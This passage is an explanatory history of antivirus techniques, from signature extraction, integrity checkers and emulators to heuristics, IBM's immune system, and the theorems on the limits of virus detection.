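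These estimates are poor as absolute probabilities because instructions depend on one another over more than eight bytes, but Kephart found that they rank the candidates well, which is enough to choose the best one. A virus might contain no good candidate, however, so the system also needs a cut-off. The patent proposes setting it by dividing the uninfected programs into three groups. The system takes thousands of sequences from the first group, estimates their probabilities from the second, and checks whether they occur in the third. The cut-off should be low enough that well under 1% of the accepted sequences occur in the third group, but high enough to accept at least 5% to 25% of the sequences absent from it. Since a virus offers many candidates, at least one will then almost certainly pass.

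Over three years, IBM used the method to extract signatures for about 1,500 viruses, and tested each signature against the whole half-gigabyte collection of real programs before release. Kephart reported that IBM kept up with new viruses using one expert working half-time, while some other vendors employed a dozen or more. He also thought the method chose better signatures than typical experts did, judging by how rarely IBM's signatures caused false alarms compared with other vendors'. But Kephart invented the method, and the paper gives no error rates. The test against real programs is stronger evidence, though it cannot rule out a match in a program IBM did not have.

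### Integrity checkers

An integrity checker looks for changes in program files. When the user installs it, it computes and stores a checksum for each program. A checksum is a short number that depends on every byte of the file. Later the checker computes the checksums again and reports any that differ. A virus has to change a program file to infect it, so this method can catch a virus that nobody has seen before.

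If the checksum were just the sum of a file's bytes, a virus could add a few more to restore the original total. Cryptographic checksums make it impractical to find a changed file with the same checksum.

Cohen favoured this approach because detecting a change, unlike detecting a virus, is decidable. He recommended checking each program just before it runs, with what he called an integrity shell. White and colleagues describe a contractor who brings an infected text editor into a company, where the virus spreads to a spreadsheet program and then to other programs and computers. An integrity shell has no earlier version of the editor to compare it with, so it cannot stop the first infection. But when an employee next starts the spreadsheet program, the shell finds that it has changed and can restore a clean copy or refuse to run it, which stops the virus from spreading further through that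 program.

The main difficulty with integrity checkers is deciding which changes are legitimate. Upgrading a program changes its files just as an infection does, so somebody has to approve each upgrade, and a user who approves every warning without reading it has no protection. The checker also has to start from a clean system. If a program already carries a virus when the checker first runs, the checker will store the infected file's checksum as the correct one.

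A virus in memory can also hide changes. Spafford explains that programs on a PC request disk access through a table of addresses, and a virus can replace an address in the table with its own. When an integrity checker or scanner reads an infected file, the virus can then supply the original contents instead. To prevent this, users had to start the computer from a clean, write-protected floppy disk before checking it, which was safe but inconvenient.

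### Behaviour blockers

Early behaviour blockers, which Kephart calls activity monitors, watched for actions common in viruses and rare in other software. A monitor could put its own address in the same table and ask the user before allowing a program to change another program or write to the boot sector. Monitors also needed no specimen of a virus, and they could stop an infection as it happened.

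But some legitimate software does the same things. An installer writes program files, and a disk utility may write to the boot sector. Kephart observed that both activity monitors and integrity checkers often interrupted normal work, and that users could come to ignore the warnings. A virus could also easily avoid a monitor on a PC, because any program had access to the whole machine and could call the disk routines directly instead of going through the table.

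### Why scanning sold better

By 1992 the US standards institute had published a buyer's guide covering all three approaches, Polk and Bassham's *A Guide to the Selection of Anti-Virus Tools and Techniques*. The infected text editor shows how they differ in practice:

| Situation | Signature scanner | Integrity checker | Behaviour blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor carries a known virus | Names the virus before anyone runs the editor | Has no earlier copy to compare | May warn when the virus tries to infect another program |
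| The editor carries a new virus | Finds nothing | Reports the programs that the virus changes later | May warn when the virus tries to infect another program |
| The user installs a harmless upgrade | Normally stays silent | Reports every changed program | May object to the installer |

Most customers wanted to know whether a disk they had just received was safe to use. A scanner could detect a known virus on the disk, but checksums, as Spinellis points out, are no help with software of unknown origin. Scanners also gave far fewer false alarms. Kephart argued that a false alarm could do more harm than a virus, because a user might delete an uninfected program and then stop using antivirus software.

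A scanner could also identify the virus, which made repair possible. Most viruses keep the host program working, since a user would soon investigate a broken one. The infected file therefore usually still contains the original bytes, and a repair program with instructions for that particular virus can put them back. A warning that a file has changed doesn't provide enough information to do this.

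In 1994 many large vendors still sold integrity checkers and behaviour blockers, packaged with a scanner. When one of these more general tools raised an alarm, the scanner could identify what had set it off.

### Someone has to meet the virus first

A signature protects users only after someone has noticed the virus, sent a specimen to a vendor and waited for the update. Noticing the virus could take a long time. By Spafford's dating, twenty-one months passed between Brain's first infection and the outbreak at Delaware, even though Brain wrote its name on the disks. A virus with no visible effects could spread for longer.

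Even after a virus was discovered, it could spread widely before the next monthly update. Bishop describes a 1987 experiment in which Tom Duff placed 48 infected programs on a busy Unix machine. Within eight days, the virus had spread to 46 systems and infected 466 files. The Internet worm of November 1988 reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day. Viruses spread more slowly by floppy disk, which gave vendors more time, but according to Kephart, many customers were running antivirus software more than a year out of date.

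The number of viruses was also growing. Around 1990 IBM's laboratory was finding a new one about every six days. By 1994 Kephart counted about 2,000 for DOS, the PC's usual operating system, with two or three more appearing each day. Automatic extraction reduced the work for each virus, but not the time it took for a specimen to arrive or for customers to install an update.

Kephart proposed to shorten these delays by putting the decoys on customers' own computers. Legitimate software has no reason to change a decoy, so a changed one almost certainly contains a virus. The computer could then extract a signature from this specimen and send it to its neighbours. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1995) reported that this "immune system" was still a prototype. It would have protected the neighbours sooner, but only after the virus had infected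 the first computer.

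## 1990–2002: Mutating viruses, emulators and heuristics

A fixed signature works only if every copy of a virus contains the same run of bytes. During the 1990s virus writers learned to write viruses whose copies shared no such run. Cohen had proved that no program can recognise every variant of every virus, but a scanner maker only had to recognise the variants that a particular virus could produce. Those variants usually still had something in common, even if it was no longer a string of bytes in the file.

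### Encrypted, polymorphic and metamorphic viruses

An encrypted virus stores most of its code in scrambled form, with a different key for each copy. Suppose the code contains the bytes 10, 20 and 30, and each copy adds its key to every byte. A copy with key 5 contains 15, 25 and 35, and a copy with key 7 contains 17, 27 and 37, so no signature from this part matches both. But a processor cannot run scrambled code, so every copy also needs a decryptor, a short routine that restores the original bytes in memory. Cascade, which appeared in 1987, used the same decryptor in every copy. In *Hunting for Metamorphic*, a conference paper from Symantec, Ször and Ferrie (2001) point out that such a decryptor is usually distinctive enough for a scanner to detect the virus, although it does not show exactly which version a file contains.

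A polymorphic virus changes the decryptor as well. Around 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE, which other writers could add to their own viruses to vary the decryptor with each copy. Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners on MtE-based viruses at the Virus Test Center in Hamburg. Most of the scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

Ször and Ferrie explain how a 10% miss rate can compound. Suppose a user replaces every file the scanner flags with a clean backup, the virus then infects all the replacements, and the scanner misses 10% of the new copies each time. The files it misses stay infected, so they accumulate. By the 22nd round, every file is infected and the scanner detects fewer than 10% of them.

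A metamorphic virus needs no decryptor, because it rewrites its whole code with each copy while keeping its function. Regswap, which a virus writer known as Vecna created in December 1998, was a simple example. Each copy carried out the same steps but used different registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. A signature with wildcards could still match it. Win32/Ghost, which researchers discovered in May 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in 3,628,800 different orders, but a signature taken from inside a single subroutine could still match it. The Zperm viruses of the same year were harder to detect, because they scattered jumps and useless instructions throughout their code and never rebuilt a constant version, so no signature could match them in a file or in memory.

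### Detection code for a single virus

Scanner makers had to write detection routines for viruses like Zperm. A signature only lists bytes to look for, but a routine is a small program that can carry out any check its author chooses.

Many routines begin by disassembling the suspect file, splitting its bytes into separate instructions. PC instructions vary in length, so a run of bytes can mean different things depending on where an instruction starts. Ször and Ferrie give the example of `66 3D 4D 5A`, an instruction common in viruses that tests whether a file is a program. In the longer sequence `BF 66 3D 4D 5A`, the same four bytes are a number that the instruction puts in a register. A plain search would report both, but a disassembler can tell them apart.

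The Puron virus inserts useless instructions and jumps between its real instructions, but it always executes the real ones in the same order. A detection routine for Puron keeps a list of distinctive real instructions in that order and moves one place down the list each time it finds the next one. If it reaches the end of the list, it reports the virus, no matter how many useless instructions and jumps came in between.

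Other routines check the structure of the file. Zmist, which a Russian virus writer called Zombie released in 2001, takes a program apart, inserts itself among the program's own instructions and puts everything back together. Ször and Ferrie called it one of the most complex viruses ever written. When Zmist encrypts itself, it makes one of the program's data sections at least 32 KB larger in memory than in the file, to make room for the decrypted code. Many compressed programs have a similar gap for the same reason, so a scanner that flagged every file with one would raise false alarms. Ször and Ferrie thought that detecting a metamorphic virus perfectly required a routine that could recover its essential instructions from any copy, and that the shortcuts some products took often caused too many false positives.

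These routines do not conflict with Cohen's theorem about variants, because each one handles a single virus or family. But to write one, somebody has to study that virus or family thoroughly. Win95/Memorial could build only 96 different decryptors, yet some products missed some of its copies, which Ször and Ferrie attributed to insufficiently careful analysis. Customers might also wait weeks or months for a new version of the scanner if their product could not accept new detection code in an ordinary signature update.

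Polymorphic viruses took more work to write than to detect. According to Ször and Ferrie, writing a new one took weeks or months, and bugs often kept it from spreading, while a researcher might need between a few minutes and a few days to detect it. One reason was that few efficient polymorphic engines were in circulation. Metamorphic viruses remained a problem for longer. *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) still described them as a challenge to the industry.

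### Emulators and the step limit

A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything else, and scanner makers used this to avoid studying every decryptor. They gave the scanner an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor. The emulator runs the suspect program one instruction at a time, and the program can change only a simulated copy of the computer's memory. If the program is a polymorphic virus, its decryptor restores the constant body in that simulated memory, where the scanner can find it with an ordinary signature. The scanner needs only enough of the decrypted body to identify the virus.

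Whether a program will ever decrypt a known virus is undecidable, by the same reduction that Evans used for infection. A scanner therefore answers a narrower question, whether the program decrypts a known virus within n steps:

```
scan(program, n):
    load program into the emulator
    repeat up to n times, or until the program ends:
        execute one instruction
        if the emulated memory contains a known signature
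            report the virus and stop
    report that no virus was found
```

This procedure always finishes. (A practical scanner saves time by searching memory only occasionally, or when the program reaches certain kinds of instruction.) However, a virus that first decrypts itself at step n + 1 gets the same result as a harmless program. Doubling the limit catches viruses that first decrypt themselves between steps n + 1 and 2n, but another virus can always do so later.

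Virus writers exploited the limit. Win95/Bistro, which appeared in October 2000, could place a block of useless code before its real instructions and run through it millions of times. This delays a scanner's emulator much longer than it delays the infected program, because emulation is slower than real execution. If a processor executes 50 million instructions a second and an emulator executes 500,000, a virus that wastes 25 million instructions delays the infected program by half a second, which the user may not notice, but delays the emulator by 50 seconds.

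A vendor has to consider the time needed to scan a whole disk when choosing n, because harmless programs can also run to the limit. With the same emulator, a limit of 100,000 instructions takes at most a fifth of a second per program, so a disk with 2,000 programs takes under seven minutes. A limit of 25 million would take up to 28 hours. The vendor can also run the emulator on its collection of known viruses to see how many steps each takes before it can be recognized, then choose a limit that catches most of them in a time customers will accept.

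The limit on emulated steps can vary by program. Ször and Ferrie recommend looking for negative features, such as instructions that no copy of a particular virus contains. When the emulator finds one, the scanner can save time by no longer checking for that virus. The scanner could also allow extra steps for a program that is changing its own code, which most harmless programs do not do.

Letting the emulator run longer doesn't help if it never reaches the virus. Zmist hides in the middle of its host program, and some runs of the host never execute it, even on a real computer. A virus can also test for small differences between the emulator and a real PC and stay inactive when it finds them.

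Metamorphic viruses never expose a constant body, but emulation can still show what their varying code does. ACG, a metamorphic virus for DOS, contains different instructions in each copy. In one class of ACG viruses, however, two registers always hold the same values when the code makes a particular request to the operating system, so a scanner can emulate the code up to that request and check them. Emulation also works on Win32/Evol, which disguises its fixed data in the file but has to assemble the real values in memory before using them. The method depended on how well each vendor had built its emulator. ACG appeared regularly in Virus Bulletin's tests, and most products still missed it from time to time.

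According to Ször and Ferrie, by 2001 most products dealt with polymorphic viruses relatively easily, and scanners with emulators had a great advantage over those without. Ször and Ferrie also say that the polymorphic viruses of the DOS years had put an end to some scanners, so "most products" here means most of those that survived.

### Heuristic scoring

Emulators and detection routines still depended on someone having analysed the virus. To find new viruses, scanner makers used heuristics, which flag suspicious features without a known specimen. A common form adds up the weights assigned to a program's suspicious features and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.

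The following invented example uses four features, with their weights in brackets:

| Program | Starts running at the end of its file (3) | Searches for program files (2) | Writes to program files (3) | Decodes part of itself (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Virus B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Virus C | No | Yes | Not visible to the scanner | Yes | 4 |
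| Software updater | No | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Compressed game | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Calculator | No | No | No | No | 0 |

With a threshold of 6, the scanner catches viruses A and B, misses C and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 4, it also catches C but wrongly flags the updater. With a threshold of 8, it misses both B and C, with no benefit over 6. No threshold classifies all six programs correctly, because virus C scores lower than the updater.

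Better features can help when changing the threshold does not. Suppose the scanner subtracts 2 from the score of any program that asks the user before changing files. The updater's score falls to 3, and a threshold of 4 now separates the viruses from the harmless programs. But a virus writer who owns a copy of the scanner can test each new virus against it and keep changing the virus until the scanner no longer flags it.

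False alarms were the main commercial worry. In June 1994 Virus Bulletin ran a feature about them titled "Heuristics: for Better or for Worse?" Kephart explained the difficulty by comparing antivirus software with the immune system, which can attack almost anything unfamiliar because the body rarely has a reason to accept foreign material. Computer users install unfamiliar software all the time, so an antivirus product has to treat new programs as harmless by default.

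Emulators made heuristics more accurate. Instead of guessing from a program's instructions what it might do, the scanner could record what it did in the emulator. Some products even imitated parts of the operating system and a disk full of files, so that a virus could infect other programs inside the emulator. Ször and Ferrie report that this was very effective and gave far fewer false positives, but they give no figures. (Sandboxes later used the same idea with much more complete environments.)

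### IBM's neural network for boot-sector viruses

IBM's researchers had a computer learn the weights from examples. Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin (1996), in *Neural networks for computer virus recognition*, describe a detector for boot-sector viruses, such as Brain. These made up only about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents. They were also easier to detect than file viruses, because a boot sector is only 512 bytes long and legitimate boot sectors all do much the same job.

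The researchers had only several hundred boot sectors to learn from, including both infected and legitimate ones. A network that took whole boot sectors as input could have memorised so small a collection without learning anything that applied to new viruses. According to *The Hot Zone*, a magazine article about IBM's laboratory, Tesauro avoided this by breaking the code into three-byte sequences and keeping those likely to occur in viruses but not in legitimate boot sectors. Training then determined how many demerits each sequence carried, and a boot sector with enough demerits counted as suspect.

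In effect, the network calculated a score like the one in the table, but its weights came from examples instead of an expert's judgement. A later version used about 30 sequences of three or four bytes. These turned out to be meaningful pieces of code, and many also appeared in general signatures that an expert had written by hand.

The network identified 80–85% of boot-sector viruses that were not in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. IBM put it into its antivirus product in 1994 and distributed it to millions of PC users. In 1997 the company reported that the network had caught roughly 75% of the new boot-sector viruses that had appeared since its release. The few false positives all came from boot sectors that added security features and did several of the same things as viruses. IBM believed that improvements, including using an emulator to decrypt the code first,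 had raised the detection rate to about 90%.

All of these figures come from IBM. The 75% figure is the most informative because it covers viruses released after the detector was in use. It is somewhat lower than the laboratory result. The false-positive rate was tolerable mainly because a PC has so few boot sectors. The same rate across all its program files would have produced far too many false alarms.

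IBM then built a similar classifier, with about 1,000 features, for viruses that infect program files. It had to recognize viruses that were encrypted with a different key in each copy. If a virus contains the bytes 10, 20 and 30, and each copy adds its own key to every byte, the difference between each byte and the next is still 10, so a detector that looks at differences can ignore the key. Many real viruses combined their bytes with a short repeating key using an operation called exclusive-or, so IBM used the corresponding kind of difference. Early tests suggested that the classifier could detect about 85% of viruses it had not seen. IBM had not yet finished testing for false positives and expected that reducing them would mean detecting fewer viruses.

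### IBM's immune system

Kephart and his colleagues at IBM developed a computer immune system to turn a heuristic alarm into a signature and a repair procedure without waiting for an expert.

In the 1994 design, each computer did this work itself and then sent what Kephart called a "kill signal" to its neighbours. An infected neighbour would clean up and pass the signal on, while an uninfected one would store the new signature without passing the signal on. The signal would therefore follow the virus and die out beyond it. But a false positive or a malicious user could also start a wave of signals, and Kephart listed protection against this among the unsolved problems. By 1997 IBM had moved the analysis to a central laboratory, because the analysis needed a lot of processing power and a database of infected files.

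The process began on the customer's PC, partly with an integrity checker that could tell most infections from upgrades. An infected file usually still contains the whole original program, whereas an upgrade discards some of it. The checker stored each program's length, some checksums and a few other details in less than 100 bytes. When a program changed, it tried to recover the original from the new file.

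Suppose a program of 1,000 bytes grows to 1,500, and the checker can still locate its original beginning and end. If a virus has inserted one block of 500 bytes, the block could start at any of 1,001 places. The checker removes 500 bytes at each place in turn and compares the checksum of the rest with the stored one. If they match, the checker has recovered the original program, and the removed block is almost certainly a virus. Computing every checksum from scratch would take days for a program of ordinary size, but each candidate differs from the last by only one byte, so the checker can update the previous checksum and finish in a fraction of a second.

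In IBM's laboratory tests, this method caught over 99% of infections by viruses that preserve their hosts, and IBM had no confirmed reports of a false positive between 1994 and 1997. About 15% of viruses overwrite part of the host instead, but none of these had spread successfully. The main weakness was that the checker needed to have examined the program before it became infected.

When the PC found a suspected virus, it encrypted a sample and sent it to the company's administrator, who could check it for confidential material before it went to IBM. The laboratory first scanned the sample with the latest signatures, in case the customer's were out of date. If the virus was new, the system ran it in an emulator with several dozen decoy programs, and opened, copied and executed the decoys to encourage infection. It could also change the date or the operating system version, because some viruses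 copy themselves only under certain conditions.

The system then extracted a signature from the infected decoys using Kephart and Arnold's method. By comparing the decoys before and after infection, it determined where the virus attached itself and how to remove it. It checked that the repaired decoys worked like the originals, then sent the signature and repair instructions back to the customer's administrator to distribute to the company's other computers.

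Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer (1997) claimed in *An immune system for cyberspace* that analysis usually took less than two minutes for a virus that infects program files and about five for a macro virus. IBM estimated that updating 1,000 computers in one organisation would take less than half an hour, and that customers elsewhere could download the update within hours of the virus's discovery instead of waiting for the monthly update.

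The system was fast only after a computer had noticed something wrong. IBM put its discovery rate at about 99% for new file viruses and 90% for new boot-sector viruses, but only 65% for macro viruses, which could spread quickly in emailed documents. IBM called the last figure unacceptably low. The laboratory's emulator also ran only DOS-style programs, although virus writers were already moving to 32-bit Windows. The planned pilot could handle only a limited number of samples at once, while IBM thought a serious outbreak might produce thousands.

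*The Internet Strikes Back*, a press report on the project, quoted Steve White of IBM as saying that only an immune system would allow cyberspace to exist, but added that some of IBM's competitors considered such claims hyperbole. The forecasts behind the project were also uncertain. In 1994 Kephart calculated that there would be about 10 million DOS viruses by January 2000 if their number kept growing at the same rate, but he advised readers to treat this extrapolation very sceptically. The later press report put the number of known computer viruses at about 12,000.

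In 1998 IBM passed the technology to Symantec, which sold it to companies as the Digital Immune System. Somayaji (2007), in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, concluded that biological metaphors had been more useful for describing malware than for helping to create defences, although immune systems had inspired some promising security technology. IBM's change of design fits his assessment. IBM replaced the kill signal, which would have spread from computer to computer like an immune response, with a central laboratory that did the work vendors' experts already did, but much faster.

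## 2000–2013: Stronger theorems and their bounded versions

IBM's immune system depended on using a specimen of a virus to work out how to detect it. Cohen had written in 1987 that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, David Chess and Steve White (2000) showed that a specimen is not always enough, by describing a virus that no program can detect without error, even if the program's makers have analysed the virus completely. *Zmist Opportunities* (Ferrie and Ször, 2001) reports that the two IBM researchers demonstrated their findings at the Virus Bulletin conference in Florida. Early the next year, the virus writer Zombie published an article titled "Undetectable Virus Technology".

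### One virus that defeats every detector

For Chess and White, a detector for a virus is a program that always stops and returns yes for exactly the programs that carry that virus. Their virus, W, starts from a program like this:

```
program original:
    if test(own text) = yes then stop
    write a new copy, with a random program in place of test

test(x):
    return no
```

The original always spreads, because its `test` always returns no. Each new copy has a different `test`, which could be any program. Most copies will fail, because a random program seldom does anything sensible. But the new `test` could be a detector D that somebody has written for W. That copy runs D on itself. If D returns yes, the copy stops without spreading, so it carries no virus and D has raised a false alarm. If D returns no, the copy spreads and can produce the original again, so it belongs to W and D has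 missed it.

Cohen's contradictory virus works in the same way, but he had to write a new one for each detector. With W, every detector fails on some version of the same virus. The two theorems differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- Cohen: for every detector, there is some virus that it gets wrong.
- Chess and White: there is some virus that every detector gets wrong.

Chess and White's statement implies Cohen's, but not the reverse. Similarly, every student in a class can get some exam question wrong without all of them getting the same one wrong.

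Even an analyst who knows every line of the original virus may be unable to write an error-free detector, because the part that varies between copies can be any program, and whether a copy spreads depends on what that program returns.

Some definitions of an algorithm do not allow random choices, so Chess and White also gave a version that replaces them with a counter, stored as a serial number. The original has serial number 0, and each copy in the main line produces two offspring. One is identical except that its serial number is one higher. The other uses the serial number to pick its `test` from a numbered list of all possible programs. If the `test` lets it spread, it produces the original again, with serial number 0. The main line eventually reaches every serial number, so every detector eventually appears as a `test`. Only these other offspring are difficult to detect, since copies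 in the main line differ only in their serial numbers and are trivial to detect.

Customers might not mind if a scanner reported the wrong virus, so Chess and White also considered a looser kind of detection. A detector "loosely detects" a virus if it always stops, returns yes for every program carrying that virus, and never returns yes for a program carrying no virus. If a program carries a different virus, either answer is allowed. W defeats this kind of detection too. When D returns yes for the copy that contains D, that copy carries no virus of any kind, so the answer is still wrong under the looser definition.

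The comparison with Cohen's theorem is exact only under the looser definition, where a detector that got no virus wrong would be the perfect detector that Cohen ruled out. Under the strict definition, a detector for one virus must not return yes for a program that carries only another. No detector could then be right about two different viruses, so "every detector gets some virus wrong" would be trivially true.

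Chess and White thought their result would have little immediate practical effect. W is barely viable, since most of its copies fail. A signature from the lines outside `test` would match every copy those lines produce. It would also match copies that stop without spreading, but Chess and White did not expect any user to object to a false alarm about something so closely related to a virus. In their view, Cohen's theorem lets researchers dismiss, without detailed study, any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown. Their own result corrects the belief that anyone with a specimen can always write a detector with no false positives.

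### The finite-memory objection

The version of W with a counter needs room for a serial number of unlimited size, and no real computer has that. The same objection applies to all the undecidability proofs, because they assume unlimited memory. As Evans acknowledged, one could determine whether a real computer ever stops by simulating it for as many steps as it has possible states.

Finite memory also removes the contradiction from Cohen's proof. A detector that counts steps needs room for a copy of the examined machine's whole memory, plus a counter about as large. It cannot fit on that machine, so the contradictory virus would run out of memory trying to run it there. The detector would need a larger computer, and it could not classify every program written for that larger computer.

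But the number of steps is far too large. A computer simulating a billion steps a second would need about ten billion years to go through every possible state of a machine with just 11 bytes of memory, and one kilobyte has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. Many programs stop or repeat a state much sooner, but a detector that must be right about every program has to allow for the worst case. Perfect detection, which is impossible on an ideal machine, is therefore still infeasible on a real one.

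In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (2013), Bueno, Compton and colleagues complained that malware researchers often repeated claims of undecidability without proof, and suspected that this affected which problems people chose to work on. A 2005 magazine article had stated that there "isn't (and never will be)" a general test for malicious code. Bueno and colleagues argued that researchers should instead put realistic limits on the attacker, as cryptographers do when they assume that an eavesdropper has limited computing time.

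They used the same step-counting argument to prove that whether a program will unpack hidden code is decidable if its memory is limited. They conceded that deciding this on a real computer would take many times the lifetime of the universe. Because limiting memory alone did not make the problem practical to solve, they and others studied narrower questions.

### Spinellis and the cost of recognising a known virus

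A scanner usually looks for known viruses on a known type of computer. In 2003 Spinellis considered how hard it is to recognise every descendant of one such virus if its length is limited and it changes with each copy. He showed that a fast and perfectly reliable detector could also solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

Solving a satisfiability problem means deciding whether a formula built from variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. With N variables there are 2^N ways to set them.

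Spinellis's virus has three parts: replication code that contains the formula, a flag that starts as false, and a counter that starts at 0. To produce the next generation, the virus reads the binary digits of the counter as values for the variables. If these values make the formula true, it sets the flag to true, and the flag stays true in all later generations. It also adds one to the counter each generation until the counter reaches 2^N.

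His worked example uses the formula "(x0 or x1) and not x0":

| Counter | x0 | x1 | x0 or x1 | not x0 | Whole formula | Flag in next generation | Counter in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | True | False | False | 1 |
| 1 | True | False | True | False | False | False | 2 |
| 2 | False | True | True | True | True | True | 3 |
| 3 | True | True | True | False | False | True | 4 |

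After four generations the virus has tried every combination of values for x0 and x1, and the flag is true because x0 = false and x1 = true satisfied the formula. If the formula were "x0 and x1 and not x0", which no values satisfy, the flag would still be false when the counter reached 4. So a file with the flag true and the counter at 4 is a descendant of the original exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

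Two variables are easy to check by hand, but with 100 variables the virus would need about 10^30 generations to try every choice. A detector that could quickly tell whether the final form is a true descendant would solve the satisfiability problem without this search. The same method would give fast solutions to every other NP-complete problem, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. Spinellis also wrote working versions of the virus in two programming languages, for a formula with six variables. The C version writes the next generation as a new source file and compiles it.

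Spinellis concluded that reliable detection of such viruses is NP-complete. This means that the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and that its own solutions are also quick to check. His construction proves that the problem is that hard, a property called NP-hardness, but he did not argue that its solutions are quick to check.

The second condition holds for the viruses in his construction, because anyone who knows values that satisfy the formula can use them to confirm quickly that the final form is a descendant. But an arbitrary virus of limited length might reach a particular form only after an enormous number of generations, and a record of them would be too long to check quickly. The general problem may therefore be harder than NP-complete. Bueno et al. and Selçuk et al. both called it NP-complete without this qualification.

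Spinellis himself described a detector that avoids the difficulty by looking for the virus's copying code and ignoring the values of the flag and the counter. It catches every descendant and runs in linear time, so a file twice as long takes about twice as long to scan.

It errs only on files that contain the copying code but could not have come from the original, such as one whose flag is true although nothing satisfies the formula. Spinellis thought users would probably accept this as "good enough". The mistake is even more harmless than he suggested, because such a file still copies itself when it runs. It is therefore a virus, though not a descendant of the original, and Chess and White's looser definition would not count detecting it as an error.

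### Limits on how a virus spreads

Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion (2006), in *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective*, restricted how a virus spreads but not how much time or memory it could use. They described spreading by a function B, which takes a virus v and a host program p and returns an infected program B(v, p). A program v counts as a virus for B if running v on any host p and input x gives the same result as running B(v, p) on x. They then fixed B and asked whether a detector could recognise every virus that spreads that way.

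The question is decidable for some choices of B, but for others it is Pi-2-complete, like the one Adleman had studied, and so harder than the halting problem. In the simplest decidable case, B combines v and p into a single program that runs v on p. Every program then meets the definition of a virus, so a detector that always answers yes is always correct.

Bonfante and colleagues called their decidable cases one of the very rare positive results on detection. They also constructed cases in which some programs are not viruses, by making B change the results for those programs. But a detector that always answers yes is useless to a customer. They also admitted that their definition covers many programs that few people would call viruses.

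They also considered a more forgiving way to detect infected programs. The detector has to flag every infected program, but it may also flag any program that behaves exactly like one. They proved that even this is impossible for some viruses. In their example, the infected programs are exactly those that stop when they receive their own text as input. Suppose that a detector R met the requirement. Then somebody could write this program:

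```
program r(x):
    if R(x) = infected
        then loop for ever
        else stop
```

Suppose r stops when given its own text. Then r is infected, so R must flag it. But r loops forever on anything R flags, which is a contradiction.

If r instead does not stop on its own text, R must have flagged it, so r must behave exactly like some infected program b. Since b is infected, it stops on its own text, so r stops on b's text too. But r stops only on programs that R clears, so R has cleared b, even though b is infected. R therefore cannot exist.

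Allowing some errors does not help here, because which errors are allowed still depends on a program's exact behaviour. Spinellis's good-enough detector only has to look for a piece of text.

### Limits on how a virus changes

In *Code obfuscation techniques for metamorphic viruses*, Borello and Mé (2008) limited how a metamorphic virus may rewrite itself. The virus cuts its program into blocks, shuffles them, and ends each block with a conditional jump that can lead to either of two others. When the program runs, the jumps take it through the blocks in their original order. The detector has to decide whether one program is such a rearrangement of another. Borello and Mé assumed that every route through the jumps is possible, a common simplification when a scanner analyses code without running it.

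They argued for both halves of NP-completeness. Given the cuts, the shuffle and the route, a program can quickly check that the route visits the blocks in the right order. To show that the problem is hard, they turned a satisfiability formula into a shuffled program. Its opening block has a different route for every choice of values for the formula's variables. Each later block leads to its proper successor only if those values satisfy its part of the formula. A route through all the blocks in the right order therefore exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

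Selçuk and colleagues later summarised this result as if it covered any metamorphic variant of a program. But Borello and Mé pointed out that the question is undecidable without the limit on rewriting.

A scanner could avoid much of the difficulty by looking for the virus's blocks in any order and ignoring where the jumps lead, unless the blocks were too short to be distinctive. It would also flag shuffled copies that run their blocks in the wrong order, but those are mostly broken viruses. Borello and Mé acknowledged that their result seemed far from real detection, in which false positives are acceptable. But they thought it could lead to viruses able to defeat newer scanners, and they built a program that rewrites code in this way to illustrate the danger.

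Venkatachalam and Stamp, in *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, cite earlier tests in which most of the metamorphic viruses that people had released were not very effective at disguising themselves. A hidden Markov model, a type of statistical model, detected even the most heavily rewritten viruses in those tests. These results are consistent with Borello and Mé's proof, which concerns the hardest cases anyone could construct.

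### Limits on the number of steps

Bueno and colleagues studied packers, which compress or encrypt a program so that it restores its original code only when it runs. In their definition, a program unpacks if it ever executes anything outside its original instructions or overwrites one of them. Without limits, whether a program unpacks is undecidable, by a reduction from the halting problem.

They then limited the number of steps and asked whether any input makes a given program unpack within t steps. They proved that this question is NP-complete. It is in NP because running the program on the right input for t steps quickly confirms that it unpacks. To show that the question is NP-hard, they described a program that contains a satisfiability formula, reads values for its variables as input, and unpacks only if they satisfy the formula.

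An antivirus emulator also runs a program for a limited number of steps, but it can finish quickly because it tries only one input or a few. Bueno and colleagues' problem is hard because it covers every possible input. If a program reads 100 yes-or-no values before deciding whether to unpack, there are about 10^30 combinations, and testing one gives little information about the others.

Legitimate software may be compressed in the same way as malware, so detecting unpacking is not the same as detecting malware. Bueno and colleagues excluded programs disguised by a virtual machine. This disguise translates a program's code into instructions for an imaginary processor and interprets them one by one. They could not define the technique precisely without relying on the details of each disguise.

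NP-completeness did not discourage them, because engineers who check computer chip designs had made great progress on problems that they also described as NP-complete. In the early 1980s, one chip-checking program, which had to list every state separately, could handle circuits with about 16 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. Later programs handled about 66 by describing large sets of states together, and by 2013 a program called IC3 could handle about 5,000.

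A circuit with 5,000 flip-flops has about 10^1505 possible states. A computer's memory also has too many states to check one at a time, but that alone does not rule out proving something useful about all of them. Some of the gains in checking circuits came from answering an easier question. One method looked only for design errors that appear within about ten steps, so it could miss any that take longer. Chip designers also want others to be able to check their work, whereas a virus writer can choose whatever code is hardest to analyse.

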